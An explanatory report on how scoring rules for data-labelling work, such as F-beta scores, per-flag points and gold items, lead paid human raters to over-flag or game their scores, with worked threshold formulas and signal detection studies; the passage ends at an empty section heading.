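# How scoring rules for labelling tasks lead raters to flag too much or game the score

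## How raters are scored, and what flagging too much means

In data labelling, people attach judgments to texts, images or recordings, usually to train or test a computer system. A rater is anyone paid to label, flag, compare or criticise these items. Research papers also call raters annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. Many projects score their raters, and the score often determines how much they earn and whether they get more work.

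For *Annotating Large Email Datasets for Named Entity Recognition with Mechanical Turk*, Lawson, Eustice and colleagues (2010) paid 798 raters on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs to highlight the names of people, places and organisations in about 20,600 emails. An email might contain a dozen names or none, so the raters had to decide how many marks to make.

Raters flag harmful chatbot answers in much the same way, except that they usually mark a whole answer. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes a similar task, in which 247 raters from the recruitment platform Prolific read transcripts of AI agents interacting and answered four yes/no questions about how the agents influenced each other.

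In other labelling tasks, the rater sees a prompt and two replies and picks the better reply. Developers use many such picks to teach a model what people prefer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that language tasks of this sort usually have no clearly correct label, because people's preferences differ.

### The basic measures

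A flag marks an item, or part of one, as having the property in question. If 100 of 1,000 chatbot answers are faulty, the base rate, the share of all items that truly have the property, is 10%. Suppose a rater flags 120 of the 1,000 answers, 80 of them correctly. Her precision, the share of her flags that are right, is 80/120, or 0.67. Her recall, the share of the faulty answers that she flags, is 80/100, or 0.80. She also flags 40 of the 900 sound answers, so her false-alarm rate is 4.4%.

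Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. She labelled 94% of the answers correctly, but a rater who flagged nothing at all would reach 90%. People who look for rare faults therefore tend to combine precision and recall in one number, the F-beta score:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the rater in the example gets an F1 of 0.73. A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more to precision. In the F2 score, where β = 2, one missed fault weighs as much as four false alarms.

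Now suppose the same rater lowers her flagging threshold, the lowest probability that an answer is faulty at which she flags it. She adds 40 doubtful answers to her list, and 8 of them turn out to be faulty.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 120 | 160 |
| Right flags | 80 | 88 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| False-alarm rate | 4.4% | 8.0% |
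| F0.5 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| F2 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Her ability to spot faults hasn't changed. The extra flags lower her pay if it depends on F1 but raise it if it depends on F2, even though four in five of them are wrong. We can calculate how low a given score pushes the threshold for flagging.

### How a score reaches the rater

Scoring affects raters most directly through their pay. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed studies of people making decisions with the help of AI, and found that 47 of the 88 papers that described their payments combined a base amount with a bonus. They caution that on platforms where people work mainly for money, payment can displace the stakes the task is meant to have.

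Some schemes pay a bonus for each flag. Lawson and colleagues paid one cent per email, plus a bonus of one cent for each person's name marked and two cents for each place or organisation. They usually paid the bonus only when a majority of the raters on that email had marked the same thing. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) describes a current scheme at Weibo, the Chinese social network, which pays users 5 to 50 yuan for a note on a misleading post. The note must pass review and be the first approved on that post, and users can earn money for at most three notes a day. Weibo's incentive rules don't fine users for notes that fail review, although users who abuse the scheme can lose the right to write notes.

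A bonus can also depend on a test, which usually consists of gold items. These are items with known answers that the customer mixes into the ordinary work. In the contract that Liu and colleagues analyse, the rater always gets base pay, plus a bonus if her answers on the gold items pass. They argue that good gold items need nearly certain answers and should look like the rest of the batch.

Access to work may matter more to raters than any single bonus. Platforms record each rater's approval rate, the share of her past jobs that customers accepted, and customers set a minimum rate for taking on their work. *RedHOT* (2022), a collection of medical questions and claims from social media, required at least 90%, and *Inter-Agent Influence* required 99%. *RedHOT*'s organisers then re-hired only raters who had followed the instructions reliably, raised the pay of the best, and gave periodic bonuses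 worth two hours' wages. Lawson and colleagues blocked ten raters who had marked no names and refused to pay for the 1,029 jobs they had done.

Lawson and colleagues also emailed raters a daily summary of their bonuses. The sample message they print lists names the rater had caught ("Mt. Hood", "Holland"), so a rater would learn which marks had earned a bonus but nothing about the others.

Centaur Labs, a Boston company, uses all of these at once. Winn (2023), in *Gamifying medical data labeling to advance AI*, reported that experts classify medical data on its app for small cash prizes. According to Centaur Labs' *Performance measurement*, a rater gets 0 to 100 points on each case with a known answer, and the company averages the rater's scores on the last 20 to 50 such cases. The rater's labels count towards the final result only while that average stays above a set level. In one contest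 that the company replays on a marketing page, *Watch a real contest decide a real case*, 48 of 94 opinions from people and AI models fell below the required level.

Centaur Labs scores raters differently depending on the task. When raters tick every option that applies, a correct tick earns the same credit as a correct omission, so a rater gains from a doubtful tick only if it is more likely right than wrong. When raters highlight names, the score is the number of characters that lie in both the rater's highlights and the correct ones, divided by the number that lie in either. On any one text, this measure ranks raters in the same order as F1 does, so a rater can gain from highlights she thinks are probably wrong. The two rules therefore give raters different incentives about when to flag, though nothing suggests that Centaur Labs intended this.

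Jin, Duggan and colleagues (2023), several of whom are Centaur staff, describe using the system on lung ultrasound images in *Expert-Level Annotation Quality Achieved by Gamified Crowdsourcing for B-line Segmentation*. Raters drew lines over signs of fluid in the lungs. About a third of the images they saw were gold items, after which the app showed them the correct lines and their score. These scores determined their places on a leaderboard, with a prize pool of $100 per contest. Raters didn't know in advance which images were gold, so they had reason to try on all of them. For each remaining image, the researchers kept only the five opinions from the raters with the best recent scores. This left 1,000 of 13,939 opinions, from 46 of the 214 people who took part. With such strict selection, the scoring rule shapes the labels even if raters never think about it, because it determines whose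 labels are kept.

### Four reasons for a wrong flag

A customer cannot tell from a false-alarm rate of 8% alone what is causing it. The rater may be unable to tell a faulty answer from a sound one. That ability can improve, as it did in the ultrasound contests, where raters drew better lines the more cases they had seen. The customer's instructions may also be at fault. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports an image-labelling experiment in which raters were 85.6% accurate with clear rules, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with general standards. Paying for accuracy raised the average much less, from 78.2% to 80.1%.

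A rater may also be careless, able to tell the difference but not paying attention. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between raters, notes that flat pay per item rewards speed over accuracy and that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments. Attention can also drift within a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to audit rather than an established effect, that such changes in a rater's state systematically distort preference labels and that the distortion carries over into models trained on them.

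A rater who honestly lowers her threshold looks as carefully as before and judges each item just as likely to be faulty, but she now flags an item when she thinks it 20% likely to be faulty, where she used to require 40%. Perhaps she read in the instructions that misses are dangerous, or learnt from her scores that they are penalised heavily. Her flags are still informative, but more of them are false alarms.

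A rater games the score when she raises it in ways she knows don't improve the labels. She might flag everything if only hits count, or learn to recognise the gold items and save her effort for those. If her pay depends on agreement with other raters, she might mark what she expects them to mark.

The last two are hard to tell apart because the difference depends on what the rater believes. A rater who adds 40 doubtful flags because F2 rewards them is behaving honestly if she believes the score reflects what the customer wants, but she is gaming it if she knows the customer will have to throw most of them away. The flags are identical in both cases, so telling them apart takes further evidence, such as gold items she cannot recognise.

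A survey by Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), reported in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, gives some idea of how mixed a paid crowd can be. They paid 1,000 people 20 cents each regardless of their answers, and left some of the platform's quality controls switched off. Of these people, 432 failed at least one of two simple attention checks. Five experts then classified the 665 respondents whose answers were less than perfect. Nearly 60% of those who had failed a check were "fast deceivers", who typed gibberish or pasted the same text everywhere. About 13% of the 665 were "smart deceivers", who kept to the required format while writing nonsense (asked for keywords, some put "one, two, three"), and many of these had passed both checks. About another 6% had given sound answers but failed a check anyway. The percentages probably do not carry over from a survey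 to a flagging task, but gold items there also seem likely to miss some cheats and catch some honest people. Gadiraju and colleagues concede that nobody can tell a person's real intentions from the response alone, so the label "deceiver" goes further than their evidence allows.

### Too much for whom?

Over-inclusion means flagging items that fall below the threshold the user of the labels would choose, so the term has no meaning until someone says what the labels are for.

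*Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014) shows how much precision and recall can depend on the number of raters who must agree before a mark is kept. Fifteen raters marked disease names in each abstract. Keeping every mark made by at least one rater gave a precision of 0.436 and a recall of 0.980. Keeping only the marks on which all fifteen agreed gave 0.984 and 0.269. Requiring six votes gave the best F score, with a precision of 0.862 and a recall of 0.883. The raters and their marks were the same in each case, so whether there are too many marks depends on what the person using them needs.

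A low threshold makes sense when a second reader checks every flag. In the example of the 1,000 answers, the looser rater sends that reader 40 more answers and finds 8 more faults. If a check takes a minute and a missed fault could hurt somebody, most customers would accept the extra checking. Lawson and colleagues similarly worried little about stray marks in their emails, because they could remove them by requiring more raters to agree. But the second reader has to be good. In part of the work for *Inter-Agent Influence*, raters judged whether flags from an automatic scorer were correct. Two raters looking at the same transcript agreed on 76% of the flags, but their kappa was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

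When the flags train a model directly, nobody removes the wrong ones first. Of the looser rater's 160 flags, 72 are on sound answers, so 45% of what the model would learn to treat as harmful is harmless. Lawson and colleagues trained name-finding programs on their raters' marks and tested them on emails that other researchers had labelled. On one collection, the program trained on every mark had a precision of 36%, counted word by word. When they kept only marks that at least two raters had made, precision rose to 71% and recall rose from 60% to 65%. It is less clear how often stray marks do this much damage. On a bigger set of 3,116 emails, the two precisions were 81% and 85%, and for people's names in one small test set, the unfiltered marks did better.

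The main question in the rest of this report is whether a score that weights recall above precision predictably leads raters to flag at a lower threshold than the users of their labels want, or to game the score. The second is whether the same happens in human feedback, meaning the ratings, flags, critiques and comparisons by people that developers use to train or test AI models. It might not. The raters in *Inter-Agent Influence* were paid a fixed sum per transcript, with a top-up to guarantee an hourly minimum, so they earned nothing more by adding a flag. A rater who picks the better of two answers has no flags to add, so if a bonus distorts her choices, it must do so in some other way. In one of the models that Liu and colleagues use for such work, she can vary only in how committed she is, and at zero commitment she picks at random.

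## Calculating how much flagging a score rewards

Let p be the rater's estimate of the probability that an item is faulty. Whether flagging the item raises her expected score depends on p. The flagging threshold that the score rewards is the value of p at which her expected score is the same with or without the flag.

### Points for each flag

Suppose a customer gives h points for a right flag, takes away f points for a wrong one, and ignores items without a flag. A flag earns h with probability p and loses f with probability 1 − p, so on average it brings ph − (1 − p)f. That is more than zero when

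p > f / (f + h)

If a wrong flag loses as many points as a right one gains, a rater maximizes her expected score by flagging any item she thinks has more than a 0.5 probability of being faulty. This threshold falls to 0.25 if a right flag gains three points and a wrong one loses one, and to 0.09 if a right flag gains ten and a wrong one loses one. Only the ratio matters, so doubling both amounts doesn't change the threshold.

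When f = 0, the threshold is zero and every item is worth flagging. In practice, flagging also takes time. If that time is worth k points, the threshold becomes (f + k) / (f + h), so a rater who gets two cents for a right mark and values the effort at half a cent should flag only when p is above 0.25, even with no penalty for mistakes. The name bonuses that Lawson and colleagues paid also carried no penalty. But a majority of raters usually had to agree for a bonus to be paid, so the relevant p was the chance that other raters would mark the same name.

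Exam candidates face the same choice when they decide whether to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which blames exam-like grading for some of the false statements that chatbots make, turns the formula around. If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors makes guessing worthwhile only above probability t. A customer who knows what threshold she wants can set the penalty the same way. She needs a loss of 0.25 points per wrong flag for a threshold of 0.2, 1 point for 0.5, and 3 points for 0.75. (The paper prints 2 for the last of these, but its formula gives 3.)

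Many scores also count the items that a rater leaves alone. Let c be the points for correctly leaving a sound item unflagged, and m the loss for missing a faulty one. Flagging still brings ph − (1 − p)f on average, while not flagging now brings (1 − p)c − pm. Flagging is better when

p > (f + c) / (f + c + h + m)

The sum f + c is how many points worse off the rater is if she flags a sound item instead of passing it, and h + m is how many points worse off she is if she passes a faulty item instead of flagging it. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the same rule for software, using costs instead of points. If each correct answer earns one point, a wrong flag loses one and a miss loses five, the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25.

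A penalty for misses therefore lowers the threshold for flagging just as much as an equal reward for hits. A customer who cuts the reward for a correct flag from three points to one and adds a two-point penalty for a miss changes how much raters earn but not when they should flag.

Centaur Labs' rule for tick-box tasks has h = c and f = m = 0, which gives 0.5. Elkan (2001) pointed out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that labelling everything positive is best whenever a false alarm scores at least as well as correctly leaving a sound item alone. Any scheme that rewards only correct flags meets that condition.

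### The threshold in an F score

In an F score the value of a flag depends on all the rater's other flags. This is easiest to see when the score is written in counts, as Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing F-Measures*, write it. If a batch contains P faulty items and the rater makes N flags, of which T are right, then

F-beta = (1 + β²) × T / (β² × P + N)

One more flag adds 1 to N for certain and adds p to T on average, while P stays the same. So the top of the fraction grows by (1 + β²)p and the bottom grows by 1. Adding to the top and bottom of a fraction raises it only if the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction was. The extra flag therefore pays only if

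p > F / (1 + β²)

where F is the score that the rater has already reached. For F1 the threshold is half the score, for F2 it is a fifth, and for F0.5 it is four fifths.

The rater described earlier added 40 flags, each with a 0.2 chance of being correct. Her thresholds were 0.55 under F0.5, 0.36 under F1 and 0.15 under F2. Only the F2 threshold is below 0.2, so the extra flags raised only her F2 score.

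A rater who flags items in order, from most to least likely to be faulty, raises her score until the next item falls below the threshold. If she stops there, F is the best score she can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that the best threshold for F1 is half the best achievable F1 if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 20% of the items judged 20% likely to be faulty are faulty. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, that threshold is never above 0.5. *Calibrated Surrogate Maximization of Linear-fractional Utility in Binary Classification* (2019) gives the corresponding condition for any β.

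Ye and colleagues showed that, on a large batch, no rule scores better than flagging every item whose true probability is above some threshold, so a rater gains nothing by, for example, skipping a few likely items. They published only the main step of the proof, and Tasche (2016) supplied the rest in *Does quantification without adjustments work?* The rater therefore only has to choose where to set the threshold.

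Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, found that maximising F-beta is equivalent to minimising the total penalty when each miss has a penalty of 1 + β² − F and each false alarm has a penalty of F, where F is the best achievable score. Putting these penalties into the points formula gives F/(1 + β²) again.

F2 also favours recall more strongly than its formula suggests. The formula weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, but that ratio holds only for a rater who can reach a perfect score. If the best she can reach is 0.72, a miss lowers her score as much as about six false alarms, and if it is 0.36, about thirteen. Even under F1, which supposedly treats precision and recall alike, a miss counts nearly twice as much as a false alarm for a rater whose best score is 0.68.

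### One rater under four scores

Suppose a rater sorts 1,000 items into five groups by how likely she thinks they are to be faulty: 50 items at 0.9, 50 at 0.5, 100 at 0.2, 200 at 0.05 and 600 at 0.01. If her estimates are right, the batch contains 106 faults on average. The table shows her scores if she flags only the first group, the first two, and so on. The scores include F0.5, F1 and F2, the three versions that *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) describes as standard.

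| Items flagged | Chance in the last group added | Right flags | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.42 | **0.74** | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 | **0.68** | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.59 | **0.72** |
| 400 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 106 | 0.11 | **1.00** | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

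She scores highest with 50 flags under F0.5, 100 under F1, 200 under F2, and 1,000 if only recall counts. Her precision at these points falls from 0.90 to 0.70, 0.45 and 0.11, even though her knowledge of the items is the same in every row. A customer who saw only the labels might conclude that they came from four raters of very different ability.

For this rater, F0.5 works like a scheme that gives 1 point for each right flag and takes away 1.4 points for each wrong one. The equivalent penalty for a wrong flag is about 0.5 points under F1 and 0.17 under F2.

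How much of this is over-inclusion depends on how many false alarms the customer would accept to catch one more fault. A customer who would accept three has a threshold of 0.25 and wants only the first two groups flagged. F1 rewards the rater for flagging just those groups, while F2 also rewards adding the third, which brings 20 more faults and 80 more false alarms. If the customer instead gave one point for each correct flag and deducted a third of a point for each wrong one, the rater's threshold would be 0.25 regardless of what else was in the batch.

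The rater gains little from the extra flagging that F2 rewards, though. If she stops at 100 flags, she still scores 0.67, only 0.05 below her best possible score. A formula for the best threshold gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and a rater may never notice a gain this small, or may not think it worth 100 more flags.

These scores are calculated from expected counts, and the counts in a real batch would vary. If the items are independent, the number of faults would usually lie between about 92 and 120. The average F score over many such batches also differs slightly from the F score of the average counts. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues treat the two separately because the methods for maximising them differ. Ye and colleagues proved that the gap shrinks to zero as batches grow, so it should hardly matter for 1,000 items, although it can matter for a batch of ten.

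### Why weaker raters should flag more

The threshold for an F score rises and falls with the score, so a rater who is worse at the task should flag more freely. Suppose a second rater cannot tell the items at 0.5 from those at 0.2, and so treats them as one group of 150 items, each with a chance of 0.3. Under F1 she scores 0.577 if she stops at 50 flags and 0.588 if she goes on to 200, so she should make all 200, twice as many as the first rater. A points scheme does not have this effect, because its threshold is fixed. With a threshold of 0.34, about the same as the first rater's under F1, the second rater would stop at 50.

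At the limit is a rater who knows nothing, and for whom every item has the same chance of being faulty. Lipton and colleagues proved that she gets the highest expected F1 by flagging everything. The threshold formula shows why. If b is the base rate, flagging everything gives a precision of b and a recall of 1, so

F-beta = (1 + β²) × b / (1 + β² × b)

If a rater can't tell items apart and a fraction b of them are positive, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 2b/(1 + b). The threshold for flagging is half of that, b/(1 + b). Each item's probability of being positive is b, which is higher than the threshold, so the rater gets the best expected score by flagging every item.

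At a base rate of 10%, flagging everything earns an F1 of 0.18 and an F2 of 0.36. A customer should know these figures before interpreting a rater's score. They rise quickly with the base rate. When half the items are faulty, flagging everything earns an F1 of 0.67 and an F2 of 0.83, which is higher than the skilled rater's best F2 in the table. Customers therefore cannot directly compare scores from batches with different base rates.

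Lipton and colleagues saw this effect in software that assigned subject terms to biomedical articles. They set a separate threshold for each of the 26,853 possible terms to maximise the average of the terms' F1 scores. The software had almost no information for predicting some rare terms, and the best thresholds for those were close to zero. As a result, it assigned several of them, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The researchers noticed nothing odd when they maximised a single F1 over all terms pooled together.

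The same would apply to a rater who looks for several kinds of fault. If the customer averages a separate F1 for each kind, she scores best by being readiest to flag the rare kinds that she understands least. If the customer pools all the flags into one F1, the threshold for every kind is half her overall score, and she does best never to flag a rare fault that she cannot recognise.

### Scoring by batch or by document

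Because the threshold depends on F, whether an item is worth flagging can depend on what else is in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being positive. If it is the most likely positive in its batch, the rater should flag it. But if the batch also has many items at 50%, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 0.33, so she should not flag it.

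This matters more when customers score each document separately and then average the scores, as they might for raters who highlight words in comments or emails. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues note that their result does not cover such averages. The incentive has to be calculated from the possible outcomes for each document, and it depends on how the customer scores a document with no faults. For such a document, recall is undefined because it is zero divided by zero, and so is precision if the rater marks nothing.

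Researchers fill the gap by convention. The organisers of a 2021 contest for programs that find toxic words in online comments computed F1 for each comment. A comment without toxic words scored 1 if the program marked nothing and 0 if it marked anything, according to *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a report from one of the entrants. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023), on toxic language in programmers' comments on each other's code, follows the same convention for precision and recall.

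Suppose a comment contains a single doubtful phrase, and p is the probability that it should be marked. Under that rule, a rater who marks it scores 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If she doesn't mark it, she scores 1 with probability 1 − p. She should therefore mark it only if p is above 0.5, whatever the value of β, including under F2. Under an F2 pooled over the whole batch, a rater with a score of 0.72 should mark the same phrase when p is 0.15. If the customer instead left clean comments out of the average, a mistaken mark in a clean comment would not lower her score, so she should mark the phrase whenever p is above 0.

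The threshold changes again if the comment also contains one phrase that is certainly toxic, because wrongly flagging the doubtful phrase no longer reduces the score to zero. The threshold for the doubtful phrase is then 0.5 under F1 and 0.27 under F2. So a rater scored on F2, comment by comment, should flag doubtful phrases more readily in comments where she has already marked a toxic phrase than in comments that look clean.

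When most documents are clean, this convention has the same weakness as plain accuracy. If one comment in ten is toxic, a rater who marks nothing averages 0.90, and one who marks something in every comment averages at most 0.10. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) used the same measure but averaged toxic and clean texts separately and gave the two averages equal weight, because its datasets had different shares of toxic texts. Marking nothing then scores 0.5. At a base rate of 10%, one toxic text counts for as much as nine clean ones, and the threshold for marking a comment's single doubtful phrase drops from 0.5 to 0.1. These measures were built to compare programs, but a customer who used one to pay raters would give them the same incentives.

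### What the formulas assume

These thresholds assume that the rater's beliefs are calibrated. Suppose she thinks the 200 items at 0.05 are as suspicious as the 100 items at 0.2. Under F2 she would then flag 400 items in all, expecting a higher score, but would score 0.61 instead of the 0.72 she could have had. The extra false alarms would come from misjudging the items, but a customer would see them as a response to the score.

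A rater may not need exact probabilities if she can see her score. Ling and Sheng note that software can find a good threshold by trial as long as it ranks the items correctly, and a rater could likewise flag slightly more or less and see how her score changes. But scores from small samples can mislead her. Lipton and colleagues worked out the case of a labeller who knows nothing about the items, for whom flagging everything is best. At a base rate of 10%, in a batch of fewer than about 90 items, flagging just one item has a one-in-ten chance of scoring higher than flagging everything. Centaur Labs' running average covers at most 50 cases, so it would probably be too noisy for a rater to learn the best threshold from it easily.

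The formulas also assume that the rater cares only about the average. Luck mostly evens out over hundreds of small payments, so ordinary caution about risk should make little difference. A dislike of losing points could matter more. Suppose each flag gains or loses one point, and a lost point bothers her twice as much as a gained point pleases her. She will then flag only when she puts the probability at 0.67 or higher, where the formula gives 0.5. The assumption fails if a bonus depends on reaching a cut-off, because points then matter to her only if they could help her reach it.

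Finally, the rater has to know the rule or have learnt it from feedback. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Their instructions stated the penalty for wrong answers, and candidates often knew how sure they had to be before guessing. A rater who sees only a monthly approval rate will find that threshold much harder to work out.

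Even a learner trained directly on a points rule may not follow it closely. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer a question or abstain, with a target accuracy in each prompt and a penalty for errors set by the t/(1 − t) formula. Under an earlier training method, the model abstained about equally often whatever the target was. The researchers traced this to a step that rescaled the rewards and, in most cases, cancelled out the size of the penalty. After they removed that step and limited the largest penalties, the smaller of their two models abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and on 49% at a target of 0.9. At the higher target, however, only about 81% of its answers were correct. People who label data for pay have far less practice with any one rule, and only experiments can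 show how far they move towards the threshold it rewards.

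## How far people shift when finding more pays more

The threshold formulas describe a rater who knows the scoring rule and always answers accordingly. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how closely real people match this description by paying volunteers different amounts for hits, misses and false alarms and counting how often they say yes. They interpret the results with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of item from their readiness to say yes.

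### Sensitivity and criterion

Each chatbot answer leaves the rater with an impression of how faulty it seems. Suppose we could put a number on that impression. Faulty answers would get higher numbers on average, but some sound answers look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine, so the two kinds overlap. The standard model assumes a bell curve for each kind, both with the same spread. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the rater's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". At a d′ of 0 she can't tell the two kinds apart at all. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate, which is something else.)

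The rater flags every answer whose number is above some cut-off. Her criterion is the position of that cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. If the criterion is positive, she flags only on strong evidence, and if it is negative, she flags even some answers that look more sound than faulty.

Both quantities come from her hit rate, which is recall under another name, and her false-alarm rate. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, give the usual formulas:

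d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

If a rater has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, the two z values are 0.52 and −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a criterion of 0.38. Suppose that after a change in her bonus, her hit rate rises to 0.90 and her false-alarm rate to 0.30. The z values are now 1.28 and −0.52. Her d′ is still 1.81, so she is as good at spotting faults as before, but her criterion has dropped to −0.38.

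In a batch of 1,000 items with 100 faults, her correct flags rise from 70 to 90 and her wrong flags from 90 to 270, so precision falls from 0.44 to 0.25. She used to flag items that were at least 18% likely to be faulty, and now she flags any that are more than 5% likely to be.

A move that large would lower even her F2, from 0.63 to 0.59. Her best possible F2 is about 0.64, with roughly 77 right flags and 130 wrong ones. A bonus for hits with no penalty for false alarms would reward the whole move, and would keep rewarding her for flagging even more.

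### The criterion that pays best

Under a points scheme, as before, a rater should flag an item when the odds that it is faulty are better than (f + c) to (h + m), where f and m are the losses for a false alarm and a miss, and h and c the gains for a hit and a correct pass. Her odds depend on the base rate b and on how much more often faulty items than sound ones give her that impression. She should therefore flag when the impression is at least L times as common among faulty items, where

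L = (1 − b)/b × (f + c)/(h + m)

In the bell-curve model, the logarithm of this ratio grows steadily with distance from the midpoint, by d′ for each standard deviation. Dividing by d′ turns the required ratio into a position:

best criterion = ln(L) / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the same formula and notes that the effects of base rate and payoffs on the best criterion simply add up. (Psychologists call L "beta". It has nothing to do with the beta in F-beta.)

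For the rater with a d′ of 1.81 and a base rate of 10%, L is 9 if all four outcomes matter equally. Her best criterion is then 1.22, where she flags 38 of the 100 faults and 15 sound items. If hits and misses together carry nine times as many points as false alarms and correct passes, the payoffs offset the rarity of faults and L falls to 1. Her best criterion is then 0, and she should flag 82 faults and 165 sound items.

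Because the formula divides by d′, people who are bad at the task should move their criterion furthest. Someone who can barely tell a faulty answer from a sound one has little reason to trust her impressions and should rely almost entirely on the base rate and the payoffs.

### People move the right way, but not far enough

*Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* describes the typical experiment, in which a person sorts stimuli into two categories, such as high and low tones or familiar and unfamiliar items. The person gains or loses something with each answer, depending on which category the stimulus belongs to. The values of the four possible outcomes make up the payoff matrix. Experimenters change the matrix but keep the stimuli the same, so a change in the answers should come from the criterion.

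People in these experiments usually shift their criterion in the direction that pays more, but not far enough to earn the most. Ackermann and Landy found this in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, where they varied how likely a target was to appear in each of two places and how much each place paid. Earlier studies cited in *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* found that people also respond too weakly to base rates.

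Zheng and colleagues provide some of the best recent numbers, although they were mainly studying confidence. They recruited 319 people on Prolific, who saw two squares of white dots for 0.3 seconds and chose the one with more dots. On some trials, a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other. On others, both sides earned the same points, but participants saw a message that one side was three times as likely to be right. There was no penalty for wrong answers, and total points determined a bonus. In theory, people should shift equally in response to both cues, because L is 3 in each case. The table gives median criteria, ignoring whether the cue favoured left or right.

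| Cue | Criterion people used | Criterion that paid best |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, shown before the dots | 0.19 to 0.23 | 0.67 to 0.69 |
| Payoff, shown after the dots | 0.23 to 0.30 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Base rate, shown before the dots | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Base rate, shown after the dots | 0.67 to 0.75 | 0.91 to 0.95 |

People shifted about a third of the way to the optimum for money and about three quarters of the way for base rates. The second figure assumes the message about base rates was accurate. In fact, the favoured side was right on only 66% of trials, and by that standard people shifted slightly too far. They weren't told after each trial whether they had been right, so they had little chance of discovering the true rate.

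Sensitivity (d′) also fell somewhat when people shifted their criterion. The researchers attribute this to the cut-off varying from trial to trial, because it is harder to hold steady away from the midpoint. *Prior Information Shapes Perceptual Confidence*, a study of 75 people with base-rate cues, found no such loss. Even so, a customer who sees a small drop in d′ after a change in pay should not assume that raters became careless.

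### Why the shift is too small

One likely reason people stop short is that moving further earns very little. Someone with a sensitivity of 1.57, about typical for the payoff trials, still earns 94% of the most she could if she ignores the payoffs entirely. Going a third of the way, as people did, brings her to between 97% and 98%. With no feedback on single answers, she could hardly notice the remaining 2% to 3%.

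A person may also care about being right. If she adopts the criterion that earns the most under unequal payoffs, her accuracy drops from 78% to 73%, because she chooses the better-paid answer even on weak evidence. With a 3:1 base rate, the same shift raises her accuracy to 83%. Someone who dislikes giving answers she thinks are wrong would therefore respond more to base rates than to money, which is the pattern Zheng and colleagues found. A rater who takes pride in accurate labels might resist a recall bonus for the same reason.

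Ackermann and Landy studied how people value money and judge chances. Three points may not feel three times as good as one, and people tend to distort probabilities too. These distortions helped to predict where each person set the criterion, but people did not choose the criterion that was best according to their own distorted values. They seemed to judge how quickly their winnings would grow as they moved the criterion away from the neutral point, and to move it further when the gain looked steep.

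In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) asked people to find a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often it was there and what finding or missing it was worth. After allowing for the uneven way people value rewards, they concluded that people maximised their expected reward and quickly learnt to do so. If so, a customer could calculate a reward scheme for any hit rate she wanted. This result is hard to reconcile with Ackermann and Landy's, but both imply that a customer who takes points at face value will predict too large a shift.

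People may also trust weak evidence too much. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, tested this with a memory task so hard that participants could hardly tell old items from new. In one version, participants played a security patrol, where a miss let a dangerous person go free or a false alarm harmed an innocent one. The sensible policy was to give nearly the same answer every time, but participants kept making the error they needed to avoid. Monetary incentives helped no more than the story did, and feedback helped only moderately. If raters behave like this, those who can barely recognise a fault are unlikely to flag almost everything, even though they should under an F score.

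### Rewarding hits or punishing misses

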